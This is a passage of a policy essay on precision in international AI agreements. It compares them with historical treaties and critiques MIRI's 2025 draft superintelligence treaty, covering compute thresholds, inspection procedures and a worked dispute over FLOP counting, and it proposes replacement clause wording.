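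AI agreements already fail the first condition. Drafters want to set limits where models become dangerous, and those same models are likely to be among the most useful. A limit far above today's models would leave more room for loose wording, but only temporarily. If training compute kept growing at the rate recorded up to 2024, developers would close a hundredfold gap in about three years.

The parties to an AI agreement would also run into a disputed term much sooner than Spain and Portugal did. The treaty of 1529 gave experts four months to meet after Portugal asked for a ruling. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could complete four training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, and at the recent pace, the length of tasks that leading models can handle would double.

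Money could settle some breaches. A developer that exceeded a limit by 30 percent could pay a fine, and governments could compensate companies for cancelled training runs. But nobody can prove that every copy of a forbidden model has been deleted, and a payment would not restore the military balance if a country had used the model to gain a lasting advantage. The Moluccas, by contrast, would still have been there if Spain had returned the ducats. A vague term is therefore much more dangerous in an agreement meant to prevent breaches that cannot be reversed than it was in 1494.

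### Where the comparison fails

AI limits differ from the 1494 line in ways that help negotiators as well as in ways that hurt them.

| In 1494 | With AI | Effect on negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Land stayed where it was | The compute needed for a given ability falls | Harder |
| Rivals could see a fort or settlement | A small computing site looks like any other building | Harder |
| Two crowns signed, and each claimed authority over its own ships | Many states would have to sign and control private firms | Harder |
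| If one crown held an island, the other did not | Any number of countries can have the same ability | Harder |
| Nobody could measure longitude at sea | Developers can count their own operations | Easier |
| A second measurement could take years | Evaluators can repeat a test in days | Easier |
| Many ports could build ships | Very few factories make advanced chips | Easier |

In 1750 Spain and Portugal replaced the Tordesillas line with a rule that each side generally kept the land it occupied. The rule worked because each could see what the other occupied, and they couldn't both occupy the same land. If two governments agreed to keep whatever AI models they had, each would keep its dangerous models without knowing which models the other had.

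Having only two parties weakened the agreement between Spain and Portugal. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him, and the Dutch began taking the Moluccas in 1605. An agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness if other countries could build advanced models, although the concentrated supply of chips would make it harder for them to catch up.

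### Signing first and measuring later

A broad commitment can also create the institutions that later make a precise one possible. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, governments promised to cooperate on research, exchange data and keep meeting, but set no limit on any chemical. Two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which had a timetable for cutting named chemicals, and they have tightened it several times since.

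The 1992 climate convention also began with a vague term. Governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how much was dangerous, but they agreed to report their emissions. In 1997, the Kyoto Protocol added numerical emissions targets for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising, so being able to measure emissions did not ensure that governments would limit them.

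Papić argues in *In Defense of Uncertainty* that open-ended rules are unavoidable among states with different interests, and takes some of her examples from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty obliges its members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith but sets no deadline. It is much more specific about inspections of nuclear material, which members without nuclear weapons must accept. Negotiators can leave the goal open if they are exact about who must report, who may inspect and when.

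The 1494 treaty specified some of this exactly, but neither crown lost anything when the caravels failed to sail, so neither had much reason to send them. An AI agreement could give its parties a reason to comply by making a benefit, such as access to advanced chips, conditional on sending data and admitting inspectors on time.

The ozone negotiators could also wait two years to set a limit without much added harm, because a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and the damage built up over decades. AI developers could train several generations of models in that time.

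## Judging a draft: the superintelligence agreement proposed in 2025

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full AI treaty, including its numerical terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models during the halt.

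The draft has fifteen articles. The first bans superintelligence, and most of the others regulate things inspectors can look for, such as large training runs, AI chips and chip factories. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and updates the definitions.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the agreement has to rely on numerical limits. Article II links these limits to the definition by stipulating that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

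### What the limits cover

The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100 chips would need to reach each training limit, under the draft's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Report it and get approval first | 7 days |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban | 73 days |
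| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 2 years |
| Cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Register it and keep it in a declared facility | – |

The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training runs on unregistered chips impractically slow. It does this for the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but an unregistered cluster of the largest permitted size could break the ban on further training at 10²³ FLOP in less than eleven weeks. This gap is serious because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so the limit on further training is the main barrier to improving them.

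The definition of a cluster is otherwise careful. It gives the speed of an H100, counts memory as well as speed, and includes examples, such as three eight-chip servers in one building. Two inspectors would nearly always agree on whether a group of chips was over the limit. The draft also specifies how to count operations at different precisions. The developer calculates the total both in 16-bit equivalents and as a plain count, and reports "whichever is higher", so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the total.

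Other parts of the count are less clear. The draft defines training as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic text doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so it apparently doesn't count, although the European rules include it. In reinforcement learning, the model uses much of the compute to attempt tasks, and the draft has no rule on whether those attempts count. It also has no explicit rule for calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

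A larger problem is that the limits apply to each training run, while the commentary refers to "the total operations used to train an AI". A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then add 9 × 10²² in each of several later runs without any run exceeding its limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ add up to 9 × 10²³. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits, which might cover this. It would be simpler to limit the total across all of a model's runs.

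### Who measures and who can refuse

Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the country must give the technical body the code, the data and "an estimate of the total FLOP to be used". The draft specifies neither a method for this estimate nor a margin of error. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges "technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" and calls for more work on them.

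Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent. But that limit led to years of accusations because the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on how to measure an explosion. The draft agreement also sets a numerical cap, but it lacks a measurement protocol like the one added to the treaty in 1990.

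An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. It passes everything it learns to both governments, which also run their own checks. The developer, the technical body and the two governments could therefore arrive at four different totals, and the draft does not specify which one counts.

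The rules on refusing access are much better. If a country withholds data, the technical body can block the training run. If the technical body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they "must be powered off", and a chip factory that inspectors cannot track has to stop production. A country that obstructs the inspectors therefore loses the use of its chips, whereas Castile could let the talks at Badajoz fail and then send its fleet.

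Inspections of suspected secret sites are the exception. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own territory. Once the council approves an inspection, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft takes these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it.

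### The restrictions on research

Better training methods would weaken a fixed compute limit, so Article VIII also restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. The article sets no number for either adverb, and researchers often cannot know how large an improvement will be until they have made it. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to forbid and which only to monitor, and would answer researchers' questions about the boundary. This makes the rule workable but dependent on the division's judgement.

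To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher called this a "kitchen sink approach" and was not sure it would work. He also warned that it assumes people do most of the research, an assumption that weakens as AI systems do more of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, using this draft as its example.

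The research ban is fairly easy to check for training runs above 10²² FLOP, because these may use only methods on an approved list and inspectors can read the code. But the agreement doesn't require inspection of smaller runs, and researchers can learn a lot from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the advantage of the transformer with experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the monitoring limit.

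### Lowering the limits and leaving

If delay "poses a security risk", the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately. The change lasts 30 days, after which the old limit returns unless both council members approve the new one. A council member might be able to block the change even during those 30 days, because Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies.

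Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax, but tightening them would be equally hard. The draft has no schedule for lowering the limits. All parties would review the agreement every three years, and if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between reviews. The technical body could still supply good evidence for a change, because Article XIII lets it test newly trained models to see what a given amount of compute can produce.

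The agreement has no expiry date. A country can leave after giving 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must give up or disable all its registered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other countries may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

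These terms would deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry as it withdrew. The draft also has no rule suspending a departing council member's veto. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that each government could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, but left this out of the draft.

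### Doubts about the numbers

Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat their numbers "only as guesses". Nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take, so they chose limits well below what the leading models use. MIRI describes the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this amount would not be enough with the methods and data available when the agreement begins.

That gamble gets worse with delay. The agreement was expected to take effect one to two years after it was drafted, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same limits. If training has become three times as efficient in the past year, 10²⁴ FLOP can now train a model as capable as one that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the draft appeared.

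The drafters also chose a lower limit even though it is harder to check. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. The evidence that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed suggests that detection gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the draft's limit.

Others have objected that the limits are too strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU only adds duties. Sixteen H100s would need about 1,000 years to match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest run in 2025. This objection would be stronger if anyone could show that models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP will stay safe as training methods improve.

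Even if the numbers were right, countries might still cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses in AI development and finds that both countries gain from the pause, but each has an incentive to advance secretly. In the model, a government that discovers cheating in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the cost and risk. If governments behave this way, a false alarm could also end the pause, so mistakes in counting compute matter a great deal.

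### A disputed count

Suppose a developer reports a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, for a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 6.67 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.67 × 10¹²) = 8 × 10²³.

Inspectors find that the developer used 1,000 H100 chips for 730 hours, or 2.628 million seconds. They assume 50 percent utilisation and get

1,000 × (2.628 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 = 1.3 × 10²⁴.

Both sides could be honest. If the chips repeated calculations to save memory, they did eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, for a total of 1.07 × 10²⁴. That corresponds to 41 percent utilisation, which is lower than the inspectors guessed. The run is 7 percent over the limit if repeated calculations count and 20 percent under it if they don't.

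What happens next depends on when the inspectors arrive at their figure.

| Stage | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Either inspector can refuse approval | How the developer could challenge the refusal |
| During training | A party that "discovers" a run over the limit must report it and halt it | Whether a disputed estimate is a discovery |
| After training | The host country acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains within five days | Who keeps the model in the meantime |
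| At the Executive Council | Both members must agree that there was a violation | A deadline, and what happens if they disagree |

The technical body can order a pause during training, but only over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which do not include an excessive operation count. It might be able to use its power to switch off chips it cannot verify, but in this case the inspectors know what the chips are doing and disagree only about the total number of operations.

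The United States and China can together rule against a developer in a country outside the council, but either can veto a finding against a developer of its own. The other government would then have only its own estimate, the presumption in Article II and the right under Article XII to take Protective Actions, which range up to sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The developer's government could reply that the presumption did not apply because the inspectors had authorised the run, but the draft does not settle whether approval for 8 × 10²³ FLOP covers a run that turns out larger.

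Protective Actions require "credible evidence", and outside emergencies a government must first try measures such as sanctions. A strike over one disputed run is therefore unlikely. But the government taking action decides whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews the action only afterwards, again by consensus. Under the draft, a government could use an honest disagreement about repeated calculations as a legal argument for an attack.

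### Replacement wording

The weakest clause is the one that asks for "an estimate of the total FLOP to be used", because the whole dispute grows out of it. Drafters could replace those words with a report of "total training compute" and add these rules:

1. Total training compute means every operation that chips perform to train the model, in this run and all earlier ones. It includes repeated calculations, attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and the generation of synthetic data for the model.
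2. Before training, the Party shall estimate the total by the formula in the Annex. During training, the Party and the inspectors shall each calculate it from the same sealed chip records, to within 10 percent.
3. If either figure reaches the limit, or the Party withholds the records, the Party shall pause the run within one hour and keep every copy of the model inside the facility.
4. If only one figure is over the limit, a referee shall recalculate the total within five days. The Parties shall draw the referee by lot from a list agreed at signature. No member of the Executive Council may veto the referee's figure.
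5. If the agreed or refereed figure is over the limit, the Party shall delete every version of the model saved after training passed the limit. Only an excess of more than 10 percent shall count as a violation or as evidence under Articles II and XII.

The first rule counts repeated calculations because inspectors would need to study the developer's code to subtract them. This gives higher totals than the European method, and negotiators could raise the limit to compensate. The rule leaves out the training of any larger model that supplied the synthetic data, since the developer may have no record of it.

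Under the second rule, neither side has to guess the utilisation. In the example, the developer would have had to forecast 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the inspectors would have refused the run. If the developer had mistakenly forecast too little, the chip records would have triggered a stop after 684 hours, about two days before the end of training. The 10 percent margin is a guess, and negotiators should replace it with a figure from trials on real clusters. The sealed records also depend on equipment that is still at the pilot stage.

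The higher figure determines whether a run is paused, so inspectors could stop a legal run by overestimating. This adds little to their power, because the draft already lets either inspector refuse a run before it starts. Copies must stay in the facility so that nobody can send one abroad during the dispute. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away but does not forbid the developer from doing so.

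The referee would be the hardest part to negotiate. The panels of 1524 and 1529 had no umpire, and in 1682 the two crowns let the pope's year to rule run out. Because the referee would be drawn from a list agreed at signature, nobody could choose one to suit a particular case, and the five-day deadline would make it harder to let the question lapse. The United States and China would give up their veto over the number but keep their veto over any punishment, which may make the concession easier to accept.

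Under the last rule, a developer would gain nothing by using up the 10 percent margin, because it would have to delete whatever it trained beyond the limit. But a government whose developer made a small, honest mistake would not face sanctions or an attack for it.
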